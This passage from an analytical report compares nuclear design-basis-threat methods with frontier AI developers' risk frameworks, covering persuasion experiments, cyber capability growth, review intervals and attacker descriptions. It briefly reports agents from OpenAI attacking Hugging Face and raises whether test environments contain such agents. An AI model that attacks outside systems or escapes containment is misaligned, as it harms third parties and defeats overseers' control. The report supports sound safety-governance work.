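Debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how well each of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 point could easily be due to chance.

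The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a message and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of factual claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more checkable claims changed opinions more. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, and participants were poor at noticing false ones.

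The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. For most, this was about ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The study also paid participants to sit through the conversations, and the persuaders were strangers to them. A friend or a trusted doctor might be more persuasive than the AI, and most people would not spend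 14 minutes debating policy with an unknown account.

A developer whose closed list covers only weapons, cyber-attacks and self-improvement could run all of the tests properly, find nothing worrying, and still release a model that persuades people better than champion debaters do.

OpenAI could reasonably answer that the study does not describe a severe harm, because it measured single conversations, the lasting effect was small, and the money went to a good cause. Severe harm would have to come from very large numbers of conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. A nuclear authority can state how large a release of radiation it considers unacceptable, but nobody has an equivalent figure for shifted opinions, so it is unclear what result would oblige OpenAI to add persuasion to its main list.

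Google DeepMind has the opposite difficulty of deciding when a model has crossed its threshold. The threshold covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind (2026) proposes to measure both how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity). But two experts could disagree about whether a shift of 12.9 points that shrinks to 1.9 is substantial. Gekker and colleagues wanted experts to be able to agree from the results whether a model had crossed a threshold, which this threshold does not yet allow.

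### Dual use

The donation experiment also shows why harm is hard to predict from a capability alone. The skill that raised money for Save the Children would be just as useful to a fraudster with a fake charity or to the app studio that ran thousands of fake dating profiles. Researchers call such a skill dual-use because it serves both harmful and legitimate purposes.

Theft and sabotage are not dual-use in this sense. A reactor has peaceful and military uses, but stealing plutonium from a vault has no legitimate purpose, so a guard who sees someone doing it doesn't have to ask why. In cybersecurity, a legitimate user and a malicious one may both start by looking for a flaw in a piece of software, and their actions differ only afterwards, when one repairs the flaw and the other exploits it.

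OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the same advances can strengthen defences and enable attacks of unprecedented speed and scale. The company was writing about Astra, a model that it soon afterwards placed at its highest cyber level, "Critical". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them to attack many well-defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. A software company would pay a lot for a model that can find such flaws, and might also want it to work out the attacks, to check which flaws are urgent.

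Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program with an undiscovered flaw. If the program's maker finds the flaw first by running an AI model, it can publish a repair, and perhaps 900 of the organisations install it before criminals learn of the flaw, leaving 100 open to attack. If criminals run the same model first, they can attack all 1,000. The number of exposed organisations therefore depends on who runs the model first, even though the model would get the same score on any test of finding flaws in either case.

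In the risk formula from the second section, the score is evidence about the attackers' chance of success, but it does not determine C, the consequence. C depends on who gets access first, how quickly people install patches, and what the software controls. Nuclear operators do not face this complication, because radioactive material cannot also be used to protect people from other radioactive material.

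Developers already take this into account when deciding how well to guard a model. Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities, but for different reasons. It thinks automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen cyber model, so stricter security would probably slow innovation too much to be justified. Defences against some biological and other weapons are hard to build, but the groups that would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Both judgements depend on assumptions about the world outside the company rather than on a capability score, and those assumptions can be wrong even when the score is right.

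### Listing only the worst harms

Developers do not need to list every harm if they can list the worst ones. A company doesn't need a catastrophe framework to deal with rude chatbots or bad tax advice. The completeness premise is then easier to satisfy, because L only has to contain every harm above a certain severity.

Few actions by a small group could kill as many people as a pandemic, which is a good argument for putting biological weapons first. One can defend a short list of such dangers by asking what could cause harm on that scale. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which excludes nearly everything criminals currently do with AI.

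But the weaker premise still has to be true, and the developers' disagreements give some reason to doubt it. If manipulation can cause catastrophic harm, OpenAI's three tracked categories are incomplete; otherwise, Google DeepMind is spending money on an unnecessary test. Only an incomplete list undermines a conclusion that a model is safe, so a developer that is unsure has a reason to prefer the longer list. A developer can also add a harm to the list before anyone knows exactly how to measure it, as Google DeepMind did with its exploratory threshold.

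Even a complete list of catastrophes leaves out smaller harms, which add up. In the dating fraud, at least 25,000 people talked to fake profiles within two weeks. Even taken together, those conversations did not come near a catastrophic threshold, but a thousand such frauds would be a serious problem. A developer using this approach can claim only that it found no catastrophic capability of the kinds it looked for. That does not show that the model is safe to release, though the public may take a passed assessment to mean that it is.

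### Testing general skills

Another way to assess unlisted harms is to test skills that many harms require. Planning, programming and correcting one's own mistakes are useful for attacks nobody has thought of yet. A model that is weak at all of them is unlikely to be very good at an unlisted kind of attack, and this is the connection that was missing in the example with u.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, OpenAI says it wants developers to agree on limits for how capable their systems may become before safeguards catch up. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, and perplexity would be one measure alongside other evaluations.

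Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability is one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better, and measuring it requires no list of harms. To compare their results, developers would have to use the same texts and divide them into comparable pieces.

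But nobody can tell from such a number what to do about a particular danger. Low perplexity doesn't identify a topic, such as viruses, that a developer could train a classifier to block. The same general skill can also have different effects. In the persuasion study, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points when it had to write short messages slowly. The underlying models had not changed, so their perplexity on a fixed text would have been the same with and without the restriction.

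General tests are more useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks, along with a model's size and origin, to decide whether a new version has changed enough to need another full assessment. An assessor can use the tests this way to notice that a model has become more capable, even without knowing what people will do with it. But the assessor no longer specifies an attacker, a target or a consequence, and so can't calculate the uplift for any of them.

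### Capabilities-based planning in defence

Military planners have also had to prepare for attacks they could not list. During the 1990s, the US Department of Defense based the size of its forces on fighting two large regional wars at nearly the same time, usually with Iraq and North Korea in mind. In this threat-based planning, as in a DBT, planners described particular opponents and asked whether their own forces could defeat them.

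The department switched to what it called capabilities-based planning in the Quadrennial Defense Review, its strategy report of 30 September 2001. It reasoned that nobody could know with confidence which country or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the means an adversary might use. They should therefore focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it would be or where the war would take place. They could prepare for surprise attacks, missile strikes, or attacks on computer networks and satellites without knowing who would carry them out.

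For AI, the equivalent would be to start from what a model makes possible. Officials would assume that many people will soon be able to use a model to find software flaws quickly, without trying to list every criminal who might do so or every target. They would then ask what hospitals, banks and water companies need to cope. The answer might be faster repairs, better backups or practice at working without computers, which would help even against attacks that nobody had listed.

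Critics of capabilities-based planning objected that it does not specify how much is enough. If each interceptor stops one missile, a country that buys 20 has plenty against an opponent with 10 missiles but far too few against one with 200. Without an opponent in mind, an armed service can justify almost any purchase by pointing to a capability that someone might have one day.

The 2001 review still used some scenarios to decide the size of the forces. It required them to defend the United States, deter attacks in four named regions, defeat two aggressors in overlapping wars, and be able to win decisively against one of the two. The department was less specific about the opponents than before, but it still planned for a certain number of wars.

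Officials who planned for AI in this way would face the same limit. They could tell hospitals to install software patches faster without describing any attacker. But to judge whether three days is fast enough, they would have to assume how quickly an attacker using the model could turn a published patch into a working attack.

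## Revising the threat when every release changes it

The fourth condition for a DBT is that the threat changes more slowly than the authority revises its description of the threat. For example, if officials assume that attackers need a week to turn a published patch into a working attack, they have to recheck that assumption whenever attackers get better tools.

### How nuclear authorities keep a description current

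The IAEA suggests reviewing the national threat assessment and the DBTs every 12 to 18 months, following the same process that produced the assessment. A review need not lead to changes. If the assessment no longer covers every credible threat, the authorities revise it, and they also revise the DBTs if the changes are fundamental.

An attack anywhere in the world calls for an earlier review if it significantly changes the threat, even if it had nothing to do with nuclear material. A change in the law that shifts responsibilities also calls for one, as does a change at a site, such as a switch to more highly enriched uranium. An operator or a regulator can also propose a review.

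Even an early review may take too long if attackers suddenly acquire a new capability. The IAEA therefore wants authorities to have a way to pass threat information quickly to one another and to operators. It also suggests elevated threat levels, each with extra security measures that operators know in advance. At one level, for instance, a site might double its guards and turn away visitors. Operators can then act at once without waiting for a revised DBT.

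These rules suit a threat that is fairly stable for most of the interval and occasionally jumps. If the threat kept growing quickly, the authority would have grounds for an early review nearly every month, and operators might never leave the elevated level.

### How fast capabilities grow

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures growth in cyber capability with a time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, uses tasks that require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent reliability, so it would succeed in about 80 per cent of attempts at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

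If the horizon doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/d)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow about 6-fold in 12 months, the IAEA's shorter interval, to about an hour and a half. In 18 months, the longer interval, it would grow about 14-fold, to nearly four hours.

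The estimate does not depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which still means at least a fivefold increase in a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's separate measurements of software tasks.

The rate has been less stable. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and the UK government publicised that figure with the institute's first report on AI trends. An authority relying on it would have expected the horizon to grow 2.8-fold in a year. Three months later, AISI's new estimate implied almost 6-fold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were part of a new, faster trend.

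An authority could work backwards from the amount of growth it is willing to tolerate between reviews. If the horizon may grow by at most a factor of g, then

longest interval = d × log₂ g

If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, an authority that tolerates a doubling must review the threat every 4.7 months, and one that tolerates 50 per cent growth must review it about every 2.7 months. If the review itself takes two months, including collecting evidence and agreeing on a text, a description that the authority renews every six months can be eight months out of date, by which time the horizon has grown 3.3-fold.

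New capabilities also spread quickly to models without enforceable safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. The UK institute found a lag of four to seven months for two open-weight models on cyber tasks. A capability could therefore spread from a model that one company controls to one that anyone can download between two reviews of a nuclear design basis threat.

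The lag gives defenders some warning. A hospital that tests its network against today's best restricted model is preparing for what anyone may be able to run in four to seven months. But two models are little evidence to plan on, and the next open-weight model may catch up sooner.

### What task length leaves out

A sixfold increase in the length of tasks a model can complete does not mean a sixfold increase in danger. Suppose the hardest step of an attack takes an expert two hours. Over a year, the length of tasks that successive models can complete at 80 per cent reliability grows from 16 to 94 minutes of expert time. The models still can't complete the hardest step at that reliability, but at the same rate of growth they can less than two months later. The number of people who can carry out the attack may therefore hardly change for a year and then jump, even though task length grows steadily.

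An attacker who can retry may not need 80 per cent reliability, so the danger may begin before the horizon reaches two hours.

AISI's tasks cover only some of the skills used in real attacks. Its larger tests, called cyber ranges, are more realistic because a model has to work its way through a simulated company network. But the networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would have to gain first. Completing a range therefore doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended hospital.

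The measurements are also weakest for the longest tasks. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests could not establish the longest task it can complete.

These limits matter a great deal for estimating harm, but less for the fourth condition, which requires only that the description of the attackers stay roughly true. Even at the slower rate of November 2025, the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete would nearly triple between annual reviews. An authority would have to revise that row of the form more than once a year, whatever the effect on victims.

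But this evidence comes from cyber and software tasks. There is no comparable evidence that models' help with manual laboratory work doubles every few months, and the 2025 trial with novices found that access to models had little effect on whether they completed its core tasks. An authority might reasonably review its assumptions about hackers several times a year and its assumptions about laboratory skills less often.

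### Gains after the assessment

A model can become more capable after its assessment, even if nobody changes its weights, because users write better instructions, connect it to better tools or let it work for longer. If they can also fine-tune it, by training it further on chosen examples, they may make it better at a particular task.

AISI's results show how much working time matters. When measuring time horizons, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per task. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. On the cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects models would do better with more.

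Users can also get more out of a model by trying a task repeatedly if they can easily check which attempt worked, so an assessor who runs each task only once can badly underestimate what the model can do.

In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports finding in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers or having the model reason step by step. It considered the risk that it had substantially underestimated the model's abilities low. OpenAI treats any single assessment as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model, according to METR's comparison of company policies.

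Developers also improve models without giving them new names. AISI tested Mythos Preview and later received a newer checkpoint, a version saved at a different point in the model's development. The newer checkpoint completed one cyber range in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. A rule requiring a new assessment only for newly named models would have missed this gain.

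An assessor can allow for later gains by setting a stricter limit at the time of the test:

limit at testing = threshold ÷ expected later gain

If the threshold is a horizon of eight hours, and better tools are likely to double the model's horizon before the next assessment, the model should stay below four hours now. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend such margins, especially for open-weight models. Where a developer would set a threshold at the level of a human expert, they suggest setting it roughly halfway to that level.

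The margin for a hosted model has to last only until the next assessment, because the developer can withdraw the model or add safeguards if users find a way to get more capability from it. Nobody can recall open weights, so the margin for an open-weight model has to cover every improvement anyone will ever make to it, which an assessor can hardly estimate.

### When each release sets the standard for the next

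Frequent assessments can still miss a large increase in risk if each one measures only the change since the last. Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises the total risk from available systems by no more than 25 per cent. If six releases in a row each raise it by 20 per cent, the regulator approves them all, and the total risk almost triples.

| Release | Total risk (start = 100) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
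|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% | 44% |
| 3 | 173 | 20% | 73% |
| 4 | 207 | 20% | 107% |
| 5 | 249 | 20% | 149% |
| 6 | 299 | 20% | 199% |

The regulator approves all six releases, and the risk triples. If it had compared each release with the original risk level, it would have rejected the second. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope" and warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk.

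The six releases can come from different developers, since each company can point to its rivals' latest model. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in April 2025 that it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would not release anything above "medium risk".

A developer can compare a model with existing ones to learn how much holding it back would help if users could switch to another, as the novices did in the earlier example. But the comparison cannot show whether the number who would still succeed is acceptable.

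Anthropic tries to separate the risk its models add from the total risk. Its policy lets it argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', and both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. These rules don't limit the total risk, but they make it harder for that risk to rise without being acknowledged.

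Fixed reference points prevent the drift. OpenAI's tools of 2021, Google DeepMind's world without generative AI and Anthropic's models of 2023 stay the same whatever a rival releases. But they become harder to use over time, because testers have to find people who can work as if the newer tools did not exist. Once every new model is far above the reference point, officials also need to know which is the most dangerous. Assessors would do well to report the increase over both a fixed reference point and what is available now.

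A developer can also prevent a series of small increases from going unassessed. Under the Anthropic policy that METR described in December 2025, the company compared a new model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, rather than with the last release. If a 25 per cent increase triggered a full assessment in the example, the first release would not trigger one, but the second would, because it would be 44 per cent above the last assessed level. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly suggests testing new models against a reference model to see whether they represent a material change.

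A reference point should sometimes move. The Frontier Model Forum lists a threshold from Meta for a model that can break into a fully patched company network protected by best practice. As defences improve, a model has to do more to cross that threshold, which is sensible because the same skill has become less dangerous. But security specialists do not agree on what counts as best practice, as the Forum points out, so a developer could raise its standard for a well-defended network and report that its model was still below the threshold.

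### Events that reopen an assessment

Developers' policies rely heavily on events, most obviously a gain in capability, to decide when to reassess a model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and internal evaluations over the previous few days. With annual reviews, a gain at a random point in the year would go unexamined for six months on average.

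A new tool or a new way of offering a model can justify another assessment even if the model stays the same. In the framework that METR quotes, OpenAI reassesses a model if the company enables fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features that make earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. The IAEA has a similar rule about changes at a site.

Incidents reveal mistaken assumptions behind an assessment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack on Hugging Face and the evidence about Astra as two reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. The IAEA says authorities should also review their assessments after incidents elsewhere. By the same rule, other developers with similar agents should have checked whether their own test environments would have contained them.

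Another company's open release should also prompt a revision of the threat, because it could make an assessment wrong even if the developer has changed nothing. Attackers can use the new model without safeguards and combine it with a stronger hosted one, much as the platform for virologists combined Claude with more permissive models. Raman and colleagues recommend assessing how models interact, because testing each model alone can understate the risk.

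Event triggers work only if someone notices the event and agrees that it matters. OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's current policy requires a separate risk analysis for a public release if the company determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The trigger in its earlier policy was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the computing power used for training that also accounts for better methods. An outsider with the right data could have checked that increase more easily.

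The earlier policy also used elapsed time as a trigger for reassessment. Anthropic had no measure for the gradual effect of better prompting and fine-tuning, so it treated a model as notably more capable after six months of such improvements. Periodic reviews are worth keeping as a backstop because many small gains can add up to a large one without any single event that would prompt a new assessment.

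Like the IAEA's elevated threat levels, developers' capability thresholds link a level of danger to stronger safeguards. Such levels allow a faster response, but only if someone has worked out the measures beforehand. According to METR, OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI was still strengthening its monitoring and containment when Astra approached that level in August 2026, about 16 months after the company adopted the framework.

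Anthropic now expects that it cannot specify in detail, in advance, which safeguards future models will need. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of prescribing a fixed set of measures. This avoids committing a company to safeguards that turn out to be useless, but writing and checking such an argument takes time that an operator with a prepared list of measures would not have to spend.

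### The schedules developers have set

Anthropic's policy of July 2026 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models, plus internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, which may come some time after its staff began using the model.

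METR found that other developers also plan assessments at set intervals. Microsoft runs a lighter assessment of its covered models at least every six months to see how much they have improved through better tools and fine-tuning. Naver, a South Korean technology company, aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. Some laws and official codes set intervals too.

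The table shows how much the time horizon would grow between reviews at each of AISI's two estimated rates.

| Time between reviews | Who uses it | Growth if the horizon doubles every 8 months | Growth if it doubles every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Naver | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6 months | Microsoft; Anthropic at the latest | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 12 months | IAEA, shorter interval | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |
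| 18 months | IAEA, longer interval | 4.8-fold | 14-fold |

Developers' intervals suit the measured rates much better than the nuclear intervals do, but that may change. Anthropic would consider one of its thresholds crossed if AI progress reached twice its usual rate and automated research was a plausible main cause. By "twice" it means two years of ordinary progress in one, so if models normally became 9 times as powerful in a year by some measure, they would become 81 times as powerful. If the horizon's doubling time also halved, to 2.35 months, the horizon would grow 5.9-fold in six months, as much as it now does in a year.

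There is little public evidence on whether developers keep to their schedules. METR's comparison covers the companies' policies but not whether they followed them. The clearest case is from Anthropic, which admitted that in 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It said the extra days had allowed better testing, and in its next policy it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

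Three days hardly matter, since the horizon grows by only about 1.5 per cent in that time at the current rate. The longer interval matters more, because it raises the possible growth between evaluations from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold. Anthropic had a fair reason for the change, as a hurried test can miss what a model can do. But the change also shows how easily a company can alter a schedule it set for itself.

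Anthropic introduced the three-to-six-month schedule in its rewritten policy of February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company has since published its first Risk Report under that policy. One report cannot show whether Anthropic keeps to the schedule, but outsiders can check the dates of later ones. Anthropic has also promised to commission a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its main procedures.

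### What constant revision costs

A developer can retrain a classifier or restrict accounts fairly quickly, but the secure buildings and hardware in the draft SL5 standard take years. If AISI's trend continued, the time horizon for cyber tasks would grow about 34-fold in the two years it might take to finish a building. AISI does not offer its trend as a forecast, and nobody should treat this figure as one. The builders still have to make some assumption about attackers two years ahead, so they need a generous margin more than frequent reviews.

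Frequent revision also makes it harder to compare one assessment with another. The first version of Anthropic's policy lasted almost 13 months. In 2026, the company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July, about a month apart on average. Some changes only clarified the wording, but one revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, so a model assessed in April was held to a different standard from one assessed in June.

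The threat covered by a security standard can change while the standard's name stays the same. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or working for a state. Anyone who checked only whether two models had ASL-3 security would have missed the difference.

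AISI measures the trend with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable but makes the test less realistic. It knows the limit understates what new models can do, but raising it would make them look better than older models partly because they had more tokens to use. It therefore keeps the limit for the trend and gives models many more tokens on the cyber ranges. A developer could similarly run one unchanged test for comparison and another with the best tools available.

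If a test does have to change, assessors can run the old and new versions on the same model. Suppose a model scores 40 per cent on the old version and 25 per cent on the new, harder one, and its successor scores 35 per cent on the harder one. The successor has improved by 10 percentage points on the harder version, but anyone who saw only the published scores of 40 and 35 would think it was weaker.

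Running an old test more often helps only while the test can still distinguish between models, and adds nothing once every new model scores close to 100 per cent. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

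## Writing down who the attacker is assumed to be

Officials can revise an assumption only if somebody has written it down. When testers clear one model and fail its successor, the successor may be more dangerous, or the testers may have assumed a stronger attacker the second time. A nuclear authority can check whether its assumed attacker has changed, because its DBT describes that attacker. AI assessors could borrow this part of the method without the rest by recording with each result who they assumed would use the model, with what resources and against what target.

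### Why a success rate needs an attacker

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network was one of AISI's undefended cyber ranges, and the model started inside it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* discloses both facts. A hospital manager needs them to work out what the result means for a real hospital. Without them, the manager might conclude that anyone with the model has a 30 per cent chance of breaking into the hospital.

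A success rate depends on three things:

P(success | model, attacker, target)

The bar means "given". A developer that publishes a score with only the model's name has left out two of the three.

### Turning the nuclear form into one for AI

Most of the fields for an attacker statement can come from the IAEA's model form.

| Field | Nearest entry on the nuclear form | What an AI assessor would record |
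|---|---|---|
| Skill | Technical skills; expertise | Training and experience before getting the model |
| People | Number | People involved, and copies of the model they run |
| Money | Level of funding | Total budget, including the cost of running the model |
| Time | Persistence | Hours or months available, and number of attempts |
| Access | Insider support | To the model: an account, fine-tuning or the weights. To the target: outside or already inside |
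| Other tools and models | Tools; software tools | Software, equipment and any other AI models |
| Safeguards | None | Which of the developer's safeguards are running |
| Target's defences | None | Patches, monitoring, and staff who respond to alerts |

The last two fields have no counterpart in the DBT because a nuclear operator uses it to test the site's defences. In an AI assessment, the developer's safeguards and the victim's defences both affect the result, so the testers must state what they assumed about each.

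Some entries need more detail than the nuclear form requires. The IAEA's only options for funding are "low" and "high", which is too vague for AI because attackers can buy better performance by letting a model work for longer. Recording safeguards as "on" or "off" is also too vague because a test might include one safeguard without another. For example, training a model to refuse is separate from OpenAI's new monitoring, which requires about 20 per cent more computing, according to The Next Web.

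For skill, the nuclear form distinguishes between using commercial software tools and developing new ones. Assessors of AI could similarly separate people who can run a ready-made AI agent from people who can build one. The IAEA also asks intelligence agencies to say how confident they are in their information. Assessors could mark each entry as measured, assumed or unknown, so that readers don't mistake assumptions for findings.

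As in a DBT, the entries also have to form a credible combination. An AI assessor can be too cautious by assuming a complete beginner with a government's budget and a stolen copy of the weights. A government that can steal weights also employs trained hackers, and is unlikely to give the model to a beginner. If someone published the stolen weights, a beginner could credibly have a copy, but still not a government's budget.

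The rule also matters when combining results. Suppose beginners succeed in 5 per cent of attempts with the safeguards on, and experts succeed in 60 per cent with them off. Neither test shows how beginners would do with the safeguards off, which an official would need to know before a developer released the weights.

### The attackers in developers' thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 specifies an attacker for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High level if it gives "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in making known weapons. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

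Anthropic's May 2025 policy similarly referred to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Google DeepMind describes its attackers as having low to medium resources. A chemist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description but has more skill than a novice. Three developers could therefore each report that a model is below the weapons threshold, even though each has ruled out help to a different group of people.

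For cyber-attacks, OpenAI describes the target in more detail than the attacker. At the High level, a model might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". At the Critical level, it might devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The user would then need little skill during the attack, but OpenAI does not specify how much money or time the user has. Those resources matter because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts could be useless to a student but very useful to a government.

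OpenAI's short explanation of why it rated Astra as Critical lacks the same fields and assumes "the right tools and access". To apply that explanation to a particular criminal, a reader would need to know whether the right tools are free programs anyone can download or software that took a research team months to build.

Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI recognises that danger depends on who the attacker is. It tracks a type of harm only if the outcome was impossible with the tools of 2021 "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". A state laboratory could already make biological weapons in 2021, so a model that helps a novice make them creates a new danger only because the attacker is a novice.

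### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI examined how much these frameworks commit developers to. They scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance.

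Scores on each criterion run from 0 per cent, for no mention, to 100 per cent, for an exemplary commitment. A promise that a company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and Google DeepMind with 20. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best performer on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but they would still be well short of the standard that SaferAI took from older industries.

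Thresholds were among the weakest parts. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for stating thresholds in numbers, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much that was. Stelling and colleagues credited OpenAI with one exception, its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which includes producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months.

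The companies also differed in how closely their tests would match real attackers. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for explaining how it would bring out a model's full abilities, and Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75. Five companies scored zero because their frameworks did not acknowledge that testers should match what an attacker could do. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as growth in attackers' skills.

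Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios. In one of Meta's, a model breaks into a well-protected company network either in a short time or for significantly less than the same service costs on the black market. The scenario specifies the attacker's spending in a way that testers could check by comparing the cost of running the model with criminals' prices.

These scores rate documents, so they cannot show what companies do in practice. A framework can also score well with a threshold that is far too high, because Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers scored Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since rewritten. The finding about numbers in thresholds is still fairly robust, because anyone can check the frameworks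 for them.

Besides frameworks, developers publish model cards or system cards, which report the results for a particular model. Stelling and colleagues left these cards out, partly because the amount of detail varies even between models from the same company. A reader may therefore find the assumed attacker described for one model but have to guess it for another.

A company has a reason to stay vague, since outsiders can see when a model crosses a precise threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. Stelling and colleagues say that xAI's Grok 4 model exceeded the draft thresholds on cyber tests, but they do not claim that this is why the company removed them.

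### A scheme with three headings

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, uses a shorter description that it developed with Concordia AI. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes each threat by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. In the dating fraud, for example, the environment would be an app that talks to strangers, the source would be the studio, and the capability would be convincing conversation.

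The laboratory uses the three headings to define red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are concrete scenarios that could contribute to those outcomes. Models below both lines are in a green zone and suitable for routine use. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and restricted deployment. Developers should suspend development or deployment of models in the red zone.

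Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models available by July 2025 and placed none in the red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber-attacks, though much stronger models have come out since. For biological and chemical risks, the lab could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. It had tested their knowledge, their ability to fix faulty laboratory procedures and how readily they answered hazardous questions. The scores alone did not show which scenario the models had made possible, and the lab concluded that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling.

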